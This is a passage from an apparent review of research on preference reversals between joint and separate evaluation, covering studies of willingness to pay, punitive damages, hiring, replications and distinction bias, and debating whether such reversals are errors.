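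Dollar amounts don't depend on category in this way, so they are a better test of whether people's valuations change. In one study, 261 residents of Austin, Texas, said how much they would contribute to each problem. When a problem came first, the average offer was $69 for the disease and $45 for the reefs. When it came second, the averages were $109 and $59. The gap grew from $24 to $50, which suggests that comparison changed the valuations themselves. But people offered more for the disease both times, so the ranking reversed only in the ratings.

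Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found a reversal that involved money. They used seven pairs of problems, each with one ecological issue and one public health issue. One group read a list of 12 to 14 problems and said how much they would pay to help with each, considering it independently of the others. Among people who named different amounts for the two problems in a pair, an average of 41% offered more for the health problem. Another group chose which of the two projects to keep if the budget allowed only one, and 66% of their choices favored health.

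One group gave prices and the other made choices, so the difference in evaluation scale could have caused this reversal. However, Kahneman and Ritov also included five pairs of problems from the same category. In these pairs, prices favored each problem about as often as choices did. If pricing and choosing generally led to different rankings, these pairs should have shown it too. This supports the idea that people had been judging each problem against others of its kind.

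### Punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. A jury normally considers one case at a time, and American lawyers are not allowed to tell it about awards in other cases, so this is close to separate evaluation. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that this makes jury awards inconsistent, because human thinking is "category-bound."

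In one experiment, 114 jury-eligible citizens set punitive damages for one or both of two cases. One case involved a child who was seriously hurt because of a faulty child-safety cap, and the other involved business fraud. Among people who judged only one case, the median award was $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who judged both, 75% awarded more for the injury, and the median awards were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud.

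Most of the change came from the fraud case, where the median award was 90% lower when people also saw the injury case. Sunstein and colleagues call the underlying process normalization. People who see a fraud case alone compare it with other frauds, and if it is a bad one they are outraged. They effectively ignore that they consider other kinds of harm more serious.

The compensation that the victims had already won could also have raised the punitive award for fraud. Participants read that it was $10 million in the fraud case and $500,000 in the injury case, and people often start their own estimates from a number they have just read. The researchers also found similar effects when people rated their outrage and their desire to punish, so compensation is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, those ratings have the same problem with the meaning of words as ratings of importance.

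### Averaging and adding

Another possible explanation for the dinnerware result is how people combine the parts of a bundle. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) builds on research that found people's overall impression of someone is closer to a weighted average of the available information than to a sum. Adding something mildly favorable to something highly favorable can therefore make the impression worse. In seven studies, Weaver and colleagues showed that the people presenting the information don't expect this.

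Adding an item to a bundle raises the total value and lowers the average value if the item is worth more than zero but less than the current average. For example, suppose a job candidate has one article in a leading journal, worth 10 points, and adds two articles in middling journals, worth 6 points each. The total rises from 10 to 22, but the average falls from 10 to about 7.3.

Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, propose that people average the values of an option's parts in separate evaluation and add them in joint evaluation. In their first study, law professors evaluated candidates for law faculty jobs. Adding middle-tier publications to a candidate's top-tier publication lowered the professors' evaluations when they saw that candidate alone, but raised them when they also saw another candidate. The professors presumably knew how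 to judge publications, so expertise did not prevent the effect.

Another of Weaver and Garcia's studies found that each additional mildly favorable item changed evaluations by about the same amount, raising them in joint evaluation and lowering them in separate evaluation. This constant effect fits adding better than simple averaging. In the example above, the first extra article would lower a simple average by 2 points and the second by only about 0.7. People may therefore be using some other rule that also penalizes mildly favorable items.

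*When Less Is More*, a paper on the evolutionary origins of such judgments, suggests that people average when they see only one bundle because average quality is easier to evaluate and remember than the sum of many separate values. The number of items can matter very little. Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 when the question mentioned 2,000 deaths a year, $78 when it mentioned 20,000, and $88 when it mentioned 200,000. People may have pictured a single bird soaked in oil and based their answer on how they felt about it.

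If each intact piece of dinnerware is worth 1 and each broken piece 0, the smaller set has a total of 24 and an average of 1, while the larger has a total of 31 and an average of about 0.78. Averaging predicts that the larger set will be worth 22% less than the smaller in separate evaluation, and students offered 29% less for it. Adding predicts that it will be worth 29% more in joint evaluation, but students offered only 8% more. The equal values are a simplification, since six cups with one saucer may be worth less than seven plates.

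Judging an amount against a reference can explain all four of Hsee's studies. Averaging doesn't explain the scarf or the ice cream, because neither is a bundle of better and worse parts. The two explanations may overlap, since Weaver and Garcia concluded that a shift in people's reference points makes them switch from averaging to adding.

### How well the results replicate

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Hsee's four studies with 403 participants and registered their plan in advance. They left out the life-size drawings of ice cream. The table gives each effect size in standard deviations, with its confidence interval in parentheses.

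| Comparison | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation: scarf ahead of coat | 0.70 (0.24 to 1.15) | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.26) |
| Separate evaluation: smaller ice cream ahead | 0.74 (0.12 to 1.35) | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.56) |
| Separate evaluation: smaller dinnerware set ahead | 0.97 (0.43 to 1.50) | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.02) |
| Joint evaluation: larger ice cream ahead | 0.92 (0.42 to 1.40) | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) |
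| Joint evaluation: larger dinnerware set ahead | 0.37 (0.02 to 0.72) | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |

The less-is-better effect appeared in all three studies, although it was less than half its original size for ice cream. The results in joint evaluation were weaker. People who saw both ice cream servings still offered more for the larger one, but the difference for dinnerware was too small to distinguish from zero.

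Klein and colleagues (2018) also replicated the scarf and coat study with a much larger sample in *Many Labs 2*, which retested 28 published findings at many sites. They adjusted the prices of the gifts for inflation and converted them into local currencies where necessary. Among 7,646 participants, the average generosity rating was 5.50 for the scarf and 4.61 for the coat. The effect was 0.78 standard deviations, slightly larger than the 0.69 they calculated for the original study.

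Many other findings in the project shrank or disappeared. In one study, by Rottenstreich and Hsee, people were more likely to choose a kiss from a movie star over $50 when the chance of getting either was small. The original effect was 0.74, but in the replication it was −0.08, slightly in the opposite direction. The successful replication of the scarf study is therefore good evidence that the effect is real. But the project tested only separate evaluation, so it can't show a reversal. It also asked for ratings of generosity, so people may have meant "generous for a scarf."

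### When only half of a reversal replicates

In their replication, Vonasch and colleagues found a full reversal for ice cream. For dinnerware, seeing both sets removed the smaller set's advantage but may not have given the larger set one.

Wong and Feldman found the same pattern when they repeated the hiring study. The candidate with better grades led by 0.47 standard deviations in separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the gap between the candidates was only 0.05 and, as in the original study, could have been due to chance, so they did not find a complete reversal. In the candy bar experiment by Habib and colleagues, however, the results were statistically significant in both separate and joint evaluation, and the joint result was stronger.

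The missing half matters less for the less-is-better effect than for reversals between options with a trade-off. If buyers have no use for six cups and a saucer, they might reasonably pay the same for both dinnerware sets when they see them together. But they should then also pay the same when they see each set alone, and the replication again found a large gap in favor of the smaller set. That gap would make sense only if buyers found the broken pieces a real nuisance, in which case the smaller set should win in joint evaluation too.

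The weak result is a bigger problem for the proposed mechanism. If comparison makes the number of intact pieces easy to evaluate, and people care about that number, they should pay more for the larger set when they see both. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about this replication, raises the possibility that the evidence doesn't support the mechanism, because the surprising result from separate evaluation replicated better than this obvious one.

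The ice cream result suggests a less drastic interpretation. People only had to compare 8 ounces with 7, and they did offer more for the larger serving. In Hsee's dinnerware study, the descriptions listed totals of 40 and 24 pieces. Students had to subtract the broken pieces to see that the larger set had 31 intact ones, and some may not have bothered. Seeing two options side by side lets people compare them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work out the difference that matters.

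## Is the reversal a mistake?

Some researchers call the reversal a bias, while others deny that any preference has reversed. It has three possible explanations. People may interpret a rating scale differently when they see one option than when they see two, so their answers change without any change in their opinions. They may learn something from the second option and sensibly revise their view of the first. Or they may be making an error by neglecting something they already know and care about. Each explanation fits some experiments better than others.

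### Is 9 larger than 221?

The case for a rating artifact starts with an experiment by Birnbaum (1999), who asked people to rate how large a number was, from 1 (very very small) to 10 (very very large). One group rated 9 and another rated 221, and the average rating was higher for 9. Presumably, anyone who saw both numbers would have said that 221 was larger. Ratings from separate groups can therefore put two things in an order that nobody believes.

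Birnbaum's explanation was that a number brings to mind others like it. 9 is large next to other single-digit numbers, while 221 is small next to other three-digit numbers. This resembles norm theory, except that the comparison may change only what people mean by a high rating, not how much they value a thing.

Leong, McKenzie and colleagues partly supported him in a reply, *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (2019). They suspected that people had confused the scale with the numbers they were rating. Someone told that 1 means very small and 10 means very large may rate the number 9 as a 9, but can't make that mistake with 221, which isn't on the scale. They repeated the study with 444 people. On the original scale, the average rating was 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221, and more than half of those who saw 9 rated it exactly 9. Participants who used a slider with no numbers on it rated 221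 higher than 9, by 3.79 to 2.61. In a second experiment, people using a scale from 1 to 1,000 also rated 221 much higher.

The best-known example of the problem resulted from the rating scale it used, but the problem also occurs with the slider. Using it, people rated −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58) and 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94). People probably rated −2 higher than 2 because it makes them think of negative numbers as well as positive ones, and it falls near the middle of that range. The number 2 may bring only positive numbers to mind, and it is smaller than nearly all of them.

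The doubt about ratings of importance and generosity therefore extends to any reversal that depends on a subjective scale. A larger sample doesn't resolve this doubt, because the thousands of people in *Many Labs 2* would reproduce an effect of the scale as reliably as a real difference in gratitude. Having the same people judge both options, as Landy and colleagues did with moral dilemmas, doesn't resolve it either, because one person can still apply a different standard to each dilemma when they see it alone.

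### Do prices and choices escape?

The studies of programmers, CD changers, ice cream and dinnerware all asked people to answer with an amount of money, so differences in how people read words like "generous" can't explain the reversals. The amount could still shift if thinking about other things of the same kind changed how much a person wanted the option.

McKenzie and Sher (2016), in *Gamble Evaluation and Evoked Reference Sets*, looked for such a shift using a gamble that Slovic, Finucane and colleagues had studied in 2002. The gamble offered a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9, and otherwise nothing. People rated its attractiveness at 9.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 20. Other people rated a worse version, in which they would lose 5 cents if they didn't win, at 14.9.

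Slovic and colleagues explained the result in terms of evaluability, arguing that $9 is hard to judge alone and that a loss of 5 cents gives people something to compare it with. McKenzie and Sher proposed instead that people compare the first gamble with others that offer only wins, and the second with others that include losses. Winning nothing is the worst outcome in a gamble with only wins, whereas losing 5 cents is about as mild as a loss can be.

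To separate the two explanations, McKenzie and Sher replaced the $9 win with a $9 loss. If the 5 cents makes $9 easier to judge, adding it should make the large loss look worse and the gamble less attractive. But the average rating rose from −6.5 to −2.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, as they had predicted.

They also compared ratings with answers that leave less room for interpretation. In one experiment, 308 students rated one of three versions of the original gamble from 1 to 20. Half then chose between playing that version and taking $2, and the other half stated the most they would pay to play it.

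| If the player doesn't win $9 | Average rating | Chose the gamble over $2 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $0 | 8.1 | 33% | $2.59 |
| Lose 5 cents | 10.9 | 45% | $3.11 |
| Lose $0 | 14.1 | 59% | $2.54 |

The first and last versions are the same gamble in different words, yet their ratings differ by 6 points. The prices show no such pattern, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The price data are poor, however. McKenzie and Sher had to discard the answers of 24% of the students who gave a price, because these students offered more than the $9 they could win.

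Choosing between a gamble and $2 resembles accepting or rejecting a single house or job candidate, since it requires no rating scale. In this experiment, the choices followed the same order as the ratings, but only the difference between 33% and 59% was statistically significant. Adding the 5-cent loss clearly made people more likely to choose the gamble in only one of the four experiments with choices. McKenzie and Sher conclude that the imagined comparison has a large effect on how people use a rating scale and a small, inconsistent effect on how much they want the gamble. They don't defend the smaller effect as rational, because other gambles a person might imagine have no bearing on whether this one is better than $2.

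Most of the artifact therefore doesn't affect prices and accept-or-reject decisions, though some of it may. How much it affects prices may also depend on how researchers ask for them. Wong and Feldman repeated the hiring study with a salary scale that had a fixed top, and some participants may have taken the top to mean "excellent" rather than a sum they would pay. But scale use can't easily explain the CD changer study, where information about distortion removed the reversal.

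### Options as evidence about the market

People may be behaving reasonably even if they really will pay more for a candidate in one mode than in the other. An employer who knows nothing about a programming language can't tell whether 70 programs is a lot. The applicants she sees are her only evidence about the others who might apply. If she sees one applicant with 70 programs, her best guess is that 70 is fairly typical. If she also sees one with 10, she will probably guess that the typical number is between the two, so 70 will look good.

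This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the employer adds $150 to a salary for each program above the number she thinks is typical, subtracts $150 for each program below it, and values S's better grades at $5,000. If she sees either candidate alone and takes that candidate's number of programs as typical, programs don't affect the salary and S gets $5,000 more than J. If she sees both and takes 40 as typical, J gains $4,500 and S loses $4,500, which puts J $4,000 ahead. She has applied the same rule each time, and only her belief about the typical applicant has changed. The figures are invented, and real people would probably not treat a single applicant as exactly typical.

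Sher and McKenzie (2014) tested this account in a two-stage experiment, which McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) describe in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*. They adapted the hiring study, using an invented programming language called YT. Candidate S had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 YT programs, while Candidate J had an average of 3.1 and had written 70.

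In the first stage, undergraduates called modelers saw candidate S, candidate J or both, and set a salary for each candidate they saw. Their salaries showed the usual reversal. They also estimated a low, an average and a high number of YT programs for the people competing for the job. These estimates differed markedly depending on which candidates the modelers had seen, and were closer to those candidates' numbers.

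In the second stage, the researchers paired each new participant, or recipient, with one modeler. The recipient read that modeler's three estimates as background on the applicants, then set a salary for a single candidate. Recipients offered more to S when their modeler had seen one candidate, and more to J when their modeler had seen both.

Every recipient saw only one candidate, so neither a difference in evaluation mode nor a comparison of the two candidates can have caused the reversal in their salaries. The modelers' beliefs about the applicant pool were enough to produce the reversal. Sher and McKenzie therefore argue that these results aren't true preference reversals, because people in the two modes may want the same things from a programmer but have different beliefs about what programmers are like.

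The experiment shows that such beliefs are enough to produce a reversal, but not that they produced the modelers' own salaries. The modelers estimated the distribution after setting salaries, and some may have chosen estimates that fitted what they had just offered. The CD changer study provides some of the missing evidence. When students read the range of distortion figures, they had less need to guess it from the changers they saw, and the reversal disappeared. Hsee and colleagues also cite Beattie and Baron, who found that changing the range affected judgments only of unfamiliar things, since people who already know the range have little to learn from a new one.

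These results fit the evaluability hypothesis equally well, because both accounts imply that the reversal depends on an attribute people know little about and that better information should weaken the reversal. But under the evaluability hypothesis, the second option makes people more sensitive to the hard-to-evaluate attribute, whereas in Sher and McKenzie's account it gives them evidence about what is normal, and they would be wrong to ignore that evidence.

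### A test that allows beliefs to change

Procedure invariance is the wrong test if the way of asking also changes what a person knows. A shopper who stops wanting a used car after reading an inspection report isn't being inconsistent. Sher and McKenzie instead propose testing for dynamic coherence, which means that a person's preferences change between two situations by as much as the person's beliefs would lead them to.

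To apply the test, researchers first measure how the situation changes beliefs, as they did with the modelers' estimates. They then measure how those beliefs change preferences when the situation stays the same, as with the recipients' salaries. Finally, they check whether the two effects together match the change in preferences they originally observed. The hiring study fails the test of invariance because the ranking changed, but it passes this one because the recipients' ranking changed in the same way.

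Dynamic coherence doesn't show that a person's beliefs are sensible. An employer could meet one applicant who had written 70 programs, become certain that every applicant had written exactly 70, and still be dynamically coherent. In Sher and McKenzie's experiment, the estimates moved in a reasonable direction, but it is harder to say how far they should have moved. One or two applicants are weak evidence about a whole pool, and the right conclusion also depends on what a person expected before seeing them.

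The attraction effect, a related effect, gives some idea of how much inference can explain. People become more likely to choose a product when researchers add another that is clearly worse than it. The worse product may lead shoppers to revise their view of what the market offers. Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997) asked people how their tastes compared with those of other consumers, and how good each product in a set was relative to the whole market. They used the answers to calculate how much the extra product would affect a rational shopper, and compared this with the same people's choices a week later. Inference accounted for most, but not all, of the effect.

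Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, defend preference reversals on other grounds. They assume that people can only roughly calculate an option's value and only roughly judge which option is better on each feature. For someone with these limits, the choice that is best on average can depend on which other options are present. Their argument concerns adding options to a choice, so it doesn't directly cover the move from one option to two.

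Dynamic coherence can permit even circular choices. Müller-Trede and colleagues (2015) invented three sound systems with three attributes that nobody could know anything about.

| Attribute | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A shopper who sees only A and B can tell that A is better on two of the three attributes but can't judge whether the gaps are large, so she can reasonably choose A. For the same reason, she should choose B over C, and C over A. These choices form a cycle, even though each is sensible given what she can see. When participants chose between such pairs repeatedly, a third of them individually showed clear violations of transitivity. This defense of her choices works only if she has largely forgotten the earlier pairs, since a shopper who remembered all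 three systems would have no reason to judge each pair as if no other system were available.

### When there is no ranking to reveal

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) extend this defense in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. They focus mainly on framing effects, in which people respond differently to equivalent descriptions, such as an 85% survival rate and a 15% death rate. They argue that the norms these effects violate depend on two assumptions, and they apply the same argument to procedure invariance and joint-separate reversals.

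The claim that the reversal must be a mistake rests on two assumptions. The first is that people have the same relevant information whether they see the options together or alone, which is often false. The second is that their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If both assumptions hold and someone gives two conflicting rankings, at least one of the rankings must be wrong.

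Completeness is a demanding requirement. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price at which they would be indifferent between the hat and the money. If they were exactly indifferent between the hat and $15, an extra cent would make them take the money. But someone without an exact price may have no preference between the hat and $15, and still have none when offered $16.

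The same can happen when options have several attributes. Suppose an employer thinks a full grade point is worth somewhere between 50 and 100 programs, but can't be more precise. Candidate S leads by 0.7 grade points, which is worth between 35 and 70 programs, while Candidate J leads by 60 programs. Since 60 falls inside that range, the employer's values don't determine which candidate is better. If he favors S one day and J the next, neither judgment conflicts with his values.

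McKenzie and colleagues also discuss people whose values conflict, using Sartre's example of a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. He endorses both duties but has no principle for choosing between them. A person deciding between cleaner air for a city and a video recorder for themselves might face a milder version of this conflict.

If a person's preferences are incomplete, a reversal may not be a mistake, but the incompleteness doesn't explain why it happens. An employer who had no ranking of two candidates and picked arbitrarily might favor either one in either mode. In the experiments, however, joint evaluation shifts people toward the attribute that is harder to evaluate. Some other cause, such as evaluability or inference, must account for that shift.

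The 2025 paper also distinguishes errors from mistakes, following the psychologist David Funder. An error is a departure from a norm in an artificial experiment, while a mistake is a bad decision in real life. To show that an error need not imply a mistake, the paper uses an illusion in which two identical tabletops, drawn at different angles, appear to have different shapes. People see them this way because the visual system treats the drawing as a scene with depth, which is usually right. One man who lost his sight at age 3 and regained it forty years later sees the tabletops as identical, but only because his vision is impaired. A joint-separate reversal could similarly be a side effect of a useful habit, learning about a market from the options it offers.

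### What better information doesn't explain

Lemli and Landy take the opposite view, writing that preference reversals "constitute a clear bias and deviation from rationality" because one option can't be both better and worse than another on the same dimension. They treat different ways of asking as equivalent because the medical treatments people are judging stay the same. Sher and McKenzie could accept that the treatments stay the same but reply that seeing a second one changes what people know. To show that a reversal is an error, one needs a case in which people learn nothing relevant from seeing the second option.

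Such cases should exist, because the inference account applies only under narrow conditions. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it is "crucial" for at least one attribute to be unfamiliar. The distribution of that attribute must also matter to the judgment. An employer has reason to care how many computer programs other applicants have written, because the employer could hire another applicant instead. It is less clear why the value of saving a given number of lives should depend on how many lives other life-saving programs save.

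Lemli and Landy describe research in which Erlandsson asked people to judge programs that each helped a different group in urgent need. When people saw the programs one after another, they rated them similarly regardless of how many people each one helped. When they saw the programs together, the number of people helped strongly influenced their ratings. Participants surely knew in both cases that saving more lives is better. But Erlandsson asked them to rate attractiveness, so some may have rated each program against what they would expect of a program for that group.

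Punitive damages are a better example because people answered in dollars. Their awards for fraud were far lower when they also read about the injured child. They already knew that children get hurt and that this is worse than losing money, so the second case mainly reminded them of something they had overlooked, though it may also have told them a little about the kinds of cases that reach a jury. If so, the reversal was due to attention rather than information, and jurors who saw only the fraud case missed a comparison that they themselves consider important.

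The clearest example of a mistake may be Li and Hsee's finding that a programmer's minority status affected pay more in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation. Minority status is not a justifiable reason to pay less, and evaluators learn nothing about what group membership is worth by seeing a second candidate, so better information can't explain the difference. The experiment varied only one attribute, so it shows an unjustified influence on pay, not a full reversal.

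A reversal isn't always a mistake when the attribute is familiar. The inference account could explain the dispute between neighbors, even though everyone understands money. A homeowner who sees only the $600/$800 settlement may notice that it divides $1,400, and reject it in the hope of an equal split that pays $700. If he also sees the $500/$500 settlement, he may conclude that an equal split would pay him only $500, which would give him a good reason to find the $600 more acceptable. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether participants reasoned this way.

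The less-is-better effect is harder to defend. Incomplete preferences can't justify it, because someone who is unsure how to trade one attribute against another can still see that more of the same thing is better. The 2025 paper acknowledges that neither of its two assumptions is needed for the rule against choosing a dominated option. But students who saw only one option couldn't knowingly break that rule, so whether they made a mistake depends on whether their price was reasonable given what they knew.

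The reversal for ice cream may have been a mistake. A cup is evidence of how much vendors normally serve. Suppose a student expects a full cup to cost $2, whatever its size. She would then value 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup at $1.60, and 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup at $2.80. She values the smaller serving more because she infers a higher price per ounce from the smaller cup. A version of the study could test this by having modelers see one cup and estimate the usual serving and price, then having recipients use these estimates to price an amount of ice cream without seeing a cup.

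The same defense doesn't work well for the dinnerware, because students already knew the store's usual price range and had less need to guess the market from the set they saw. Students who saw only the larger set probably didn't offer less because they suspected that its nine broken pieces meant hidden cracks in the others. Students who saw both sets had the same reason for suspicion, and they still offered more for the larger set. It seems more likely that students who saw it alone let the broken pieces lower their price for the 31 intact ones, which is an error in the ordinary sense.

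### Do people disown their answers?

Another way to identify an error is to ask the people who made it. Kahneman and Tversky came to favor this approach for framing effects. They proposed that the decision maker should consider both versions of a problem and then decide whether the difference between them justifies different choices. They also claimed that people who give conflicting answers typically wish they had been consistent. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) point out that this claim rested on anecdotes.

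The data are mixed. Frisch (1993) studied people who had responded differently to two versions of a problem about a deadly disease, one describing lives saved and the other deaths. In one experiment, 69% of them said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same, but in another, only 47% did.

McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate how lean some ground beef was when it was labeled 85% lean, and again when it was labeled 15% fat. Forty-five percent of participants gave different ratings. The researchers then showed them both descriptions together and explained that the two were equivalent, but only 15% of all participants changed an answer. Another 2% did so after reading arguments for and against being consistent. People who had given different ratings tended to consider doing so slightly reasonable. The researchers warn that the result may depend on how they worded the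 arguments, and note that Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached rather different conclusions with another method.

People seem more willing to change their answers when they stand to lose money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed people whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them. Most eventually changed an answer, perhaps partly because the interviewers persuaded them.

None of these studies tests a pure joint-separate reversal, and a simple test would not settle whether the reversal is a mistake. Suppose an employer sets a salary for candidate J alone, then sees candidate S and raises it. Both the error account and the inference account predict this, because new information is a good reason to change an answer. It would be more useful to ask her whether her first salary was reasonable given what she knew at the time. An employer who had never heard of YT could easily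 say yes. A juror who sharply cut an award for fraud after reading about an injured child would find it harder to defend her first figure, unless she could name something she had learned from the second case.

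## Which ranking should be trusted?

An employer may prefer one candidate when she compares two side by side and the other when she evaluates each alone. She can hire only one, so she has to decide which ranking to act on, even if neither is a mistake.

Joint evaluation seems safer because it gives the evaluator more information. She can see, for example, that one programmer has written seven times as many programs as the other. Comparison can also reduce the influence of attributes that shouldn't count, as Li and Hsee found for the effect of minority status on pay.

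### Hiring by score or by gender

*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) tested whether joint evaluation would weaken gender stereotypes when people had money at stake. The figures here come from that working paper, which preceded the 2016 journal version.

In the first stage, 180 people each did two rounds of a task. Eighty added up sets of five two-digit numbers, a task people tend to associate with men. The other 100 searched for words in a grid of letters, which people tend to associate with women. In the second stage, participants acting as employers read about one or two of these people. They learned each person's gender and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. They could choose someone they had read about or take a person at random from the pool. They earned $1 for every correct answer this person had given in the second round.

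In separate evaluation, 202 employers each saw a man or a woman who had scored 9 or 10. In joint evaluation, 126 employers each saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 10 and the other 9. The researchers kept the scores close to the average because they expected stereotypes to matter most when the decision was close.

Gender predicted second-round scores poorly. In the math task, men averaged 10.6 and women 10.0, a gap that chance would produce more than a third of the time. First-round scores were a much better predictor, since each extra correct answer in the first round predicted about 0.85 more in the second. Even if the gender gap was real, a woman who had scored 10 in the first round was a better choice than a man who had scored 9. The table shows how often employers chose each of them.

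| What employers saw in the math task | Chose the man who scored 9 | Chose the woman who scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 65% | 44% |
| Both candidates | 3% | 57% |

Employers who saw both candidates had three options instead of two, so choosing at random would have lowered every rate from 50% to 33%, but the woman's rate rose. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the below-average candidate in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation. In separate evaluation, employers chose candidates whose gender matched the stereotype for the task 66% of the time. In joint evaluation, they chose these candidates 32% of the time and the other candidates 31%.

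The evidence that scores gained influence is stronger than the evidence that gender lost it. When Bohnet and colleagues estimated both changes together, only the change for scores was statistically significant. The groups were also small, with an average of about 25 employers judging each kind of single candidate and 32 judging each kind of pair, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Employers who saw one candidate knew the average was 10, so they could tell that 9 was slightly below it. Many chose the man with 9 anyway, which suggests the score wasn't hard to evaluate in the usual sense. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *How Can Organizations Promote Gender Equality?*, Bohnet says evaluators tend to compare a candidate with the people who usually hold that kind of job. A second candidate gives them a real person to compare with instead.

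Bohnet and colleagues also suggest that a second candidate gives employers more evidence about men and women in general, which is a version of the inference account. In their model, an employer believes that men average h points above the overall mean and women h points below it. After seeing a woman who scored 10 and a man who scored 9, she prefers the woman to a random draw if

h ≤ τ²/σ².

Here σ² is the variance of individual scores, and τ² is the variance of her belief about h, which is larger when she is less sure. The math scores had a standard deviation of about 3.1, so σ² is about 9.5. If she expects men to average 10.5 and women 9.5, h is 0.5 and τ² must be at least 4.8. The standard deviation of her belief about h would then be at least 2.2 points, more than four times h, so she would have to be very unsure of the stereotype.

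The model has a second problem, because an employer who meets this condition would also have turned down the man with 9 if she had seen him alone. The 57% who chose the woman and the 65% who chose the man add up to more than 100%, so the model alone can't easily account for both. Some employers may have disliked the random draw, since those who were more cautious about risk were more likely to choose a candidate they had read about.

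Another 110 employers each saw one average performer and learned that person's second-round score, which would determine the employer's pay, so they had nothing left to predict. The preference for the stereotyped gender disappeared. In the math task, 41% of employers shown a woman chose her, and 35% of those shown a man chose him. Employers in the main experiment had therefore probably acted on mistaken beliefs about ability, not on a dislike of women doing math. Better information can apparently correct such beliefs without a side-by-side comparison.

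Companies often compare applicants for junior jobs but decide on promotions one person at a time. Bohnet and colleagues recommend comparing candidates for promotion too, whenever possible. But the employers in their experiment had only a score and a few personal details to consider, and the score was clearly what mattered. A real promotion file contains many attributes, and a comparison may draw attention to the wrong one, whether a manager or a language model does the screening.

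### Living with only one option

One argument for trusting separate evaluation is that people usually live with only the option they chose. A buyer who compares two houses notices that one is 1,000 square feet larger. Once she has moved into the larger one, she rarely thinks about the other, and the extra space may add little to her happiness. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people who compare options tend to overestimate how much a difference between them will matter later, a tendency they call distinction bias.

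They expect the bias only when the options differ in degree, because someone who sees one value alone can often tell only whether it is good or bad. Winning $2,000 in a casino may therefore feel about as good as winning $4,000, but winning $1,000 feels very different from losing $1,000, even to someone who experiences only one of them. People who compare the outcomes in advance should therefore overestimate the difference between winning $2,000 and $4,000, but not the difference between winning and losing $1,000.

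Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy they would be with each. Others read only one figure and rated how they would feel. The scale ran from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy).

| Copies sold | Average rating in joint evaluation | Average rating in separate evaluation |
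|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 copies sold to 240 raised the rating by 5.20 points in joint evaluation but by only 0.72 in separate evaluation. Going from no copies to 80 raised it by only 1.68 points in joint evaluation but by 4.96 in separate evaluation. Comparing the outcomes thus made students overestimate the difference between selling 80 copies and 240, and underestimate the difference between selling some and selling none. In a follow-up where the outcomes were grades from a professor, which students know how to judge, ratings were almost identical in the two modes.

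A student who rates four outcomes on one scale may spread the ratings out to show how the outcomes rank, so a 3 for selling 80 copies could mean "low for this list" rather than "unhappy." The poem study also measured only imagined happiness. A third study partly avoided both problems by giving people a choice with real consequences.

In that study, 243 students in China ate chocolate while writing about an event in their lives. They could write about a failure and eat a 15-gram chocolate, or write about a success and eat a 5-gram one. Of those who chose for themselves, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, as did 65% of those who chose for other students.

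Those who wrote about a success ended up happier. Among the students who chose for themselves, average happiness was 2.61 for the success and 0.09 for the failure, on a scale from −4 to 4. Students who were already happier may have been more likely to choose the success. But the gap was even larger (2.41 against −0.71) among students whom the researchers gave one combination of writing task and chocolate without mentioning the other. The size of the chocolate made no clear difference to how much this group enjoyed eating it.

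People could have chosen the larger chocolate for a reason other than happiness, so Hsee and Zhang asked another 33 students which combination would make others happier. Of these, 66% picked the failure with the larger chocolate. Most people therefore seem to have predicted wrongly, at least about their feelings during a short task. This is only weak evidence for Hsee and Zhang's suggestion that someone may be happier in an interesting job at $60,000 a year than in a tedious one at $70,000. An extra $10,000 a year can pay for a child's education or a comfortable retirement, even if the person seldom notices the difference in salary.

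Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the first two of Hsee and Zhang's studies with 824 people recruited online. The poem study replicated, including the finding that comparison didn't make people overestimate the difference between selling no copies and selling 80.

Of the two original studies, only the second measured real experience, and it did not replicate. In the original, people who compared reading 10 and 25 positive words, such as "love" and "win," predicted that the longer list would make them happier. But people who read just one of the lists were about equally happy whichever one they read. Negative words produced the same pattern. In the replication, participants copied and pasted the words, and those who compared the tasks didn't consistently overestimate the difference. The change of task might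 explain the failure.

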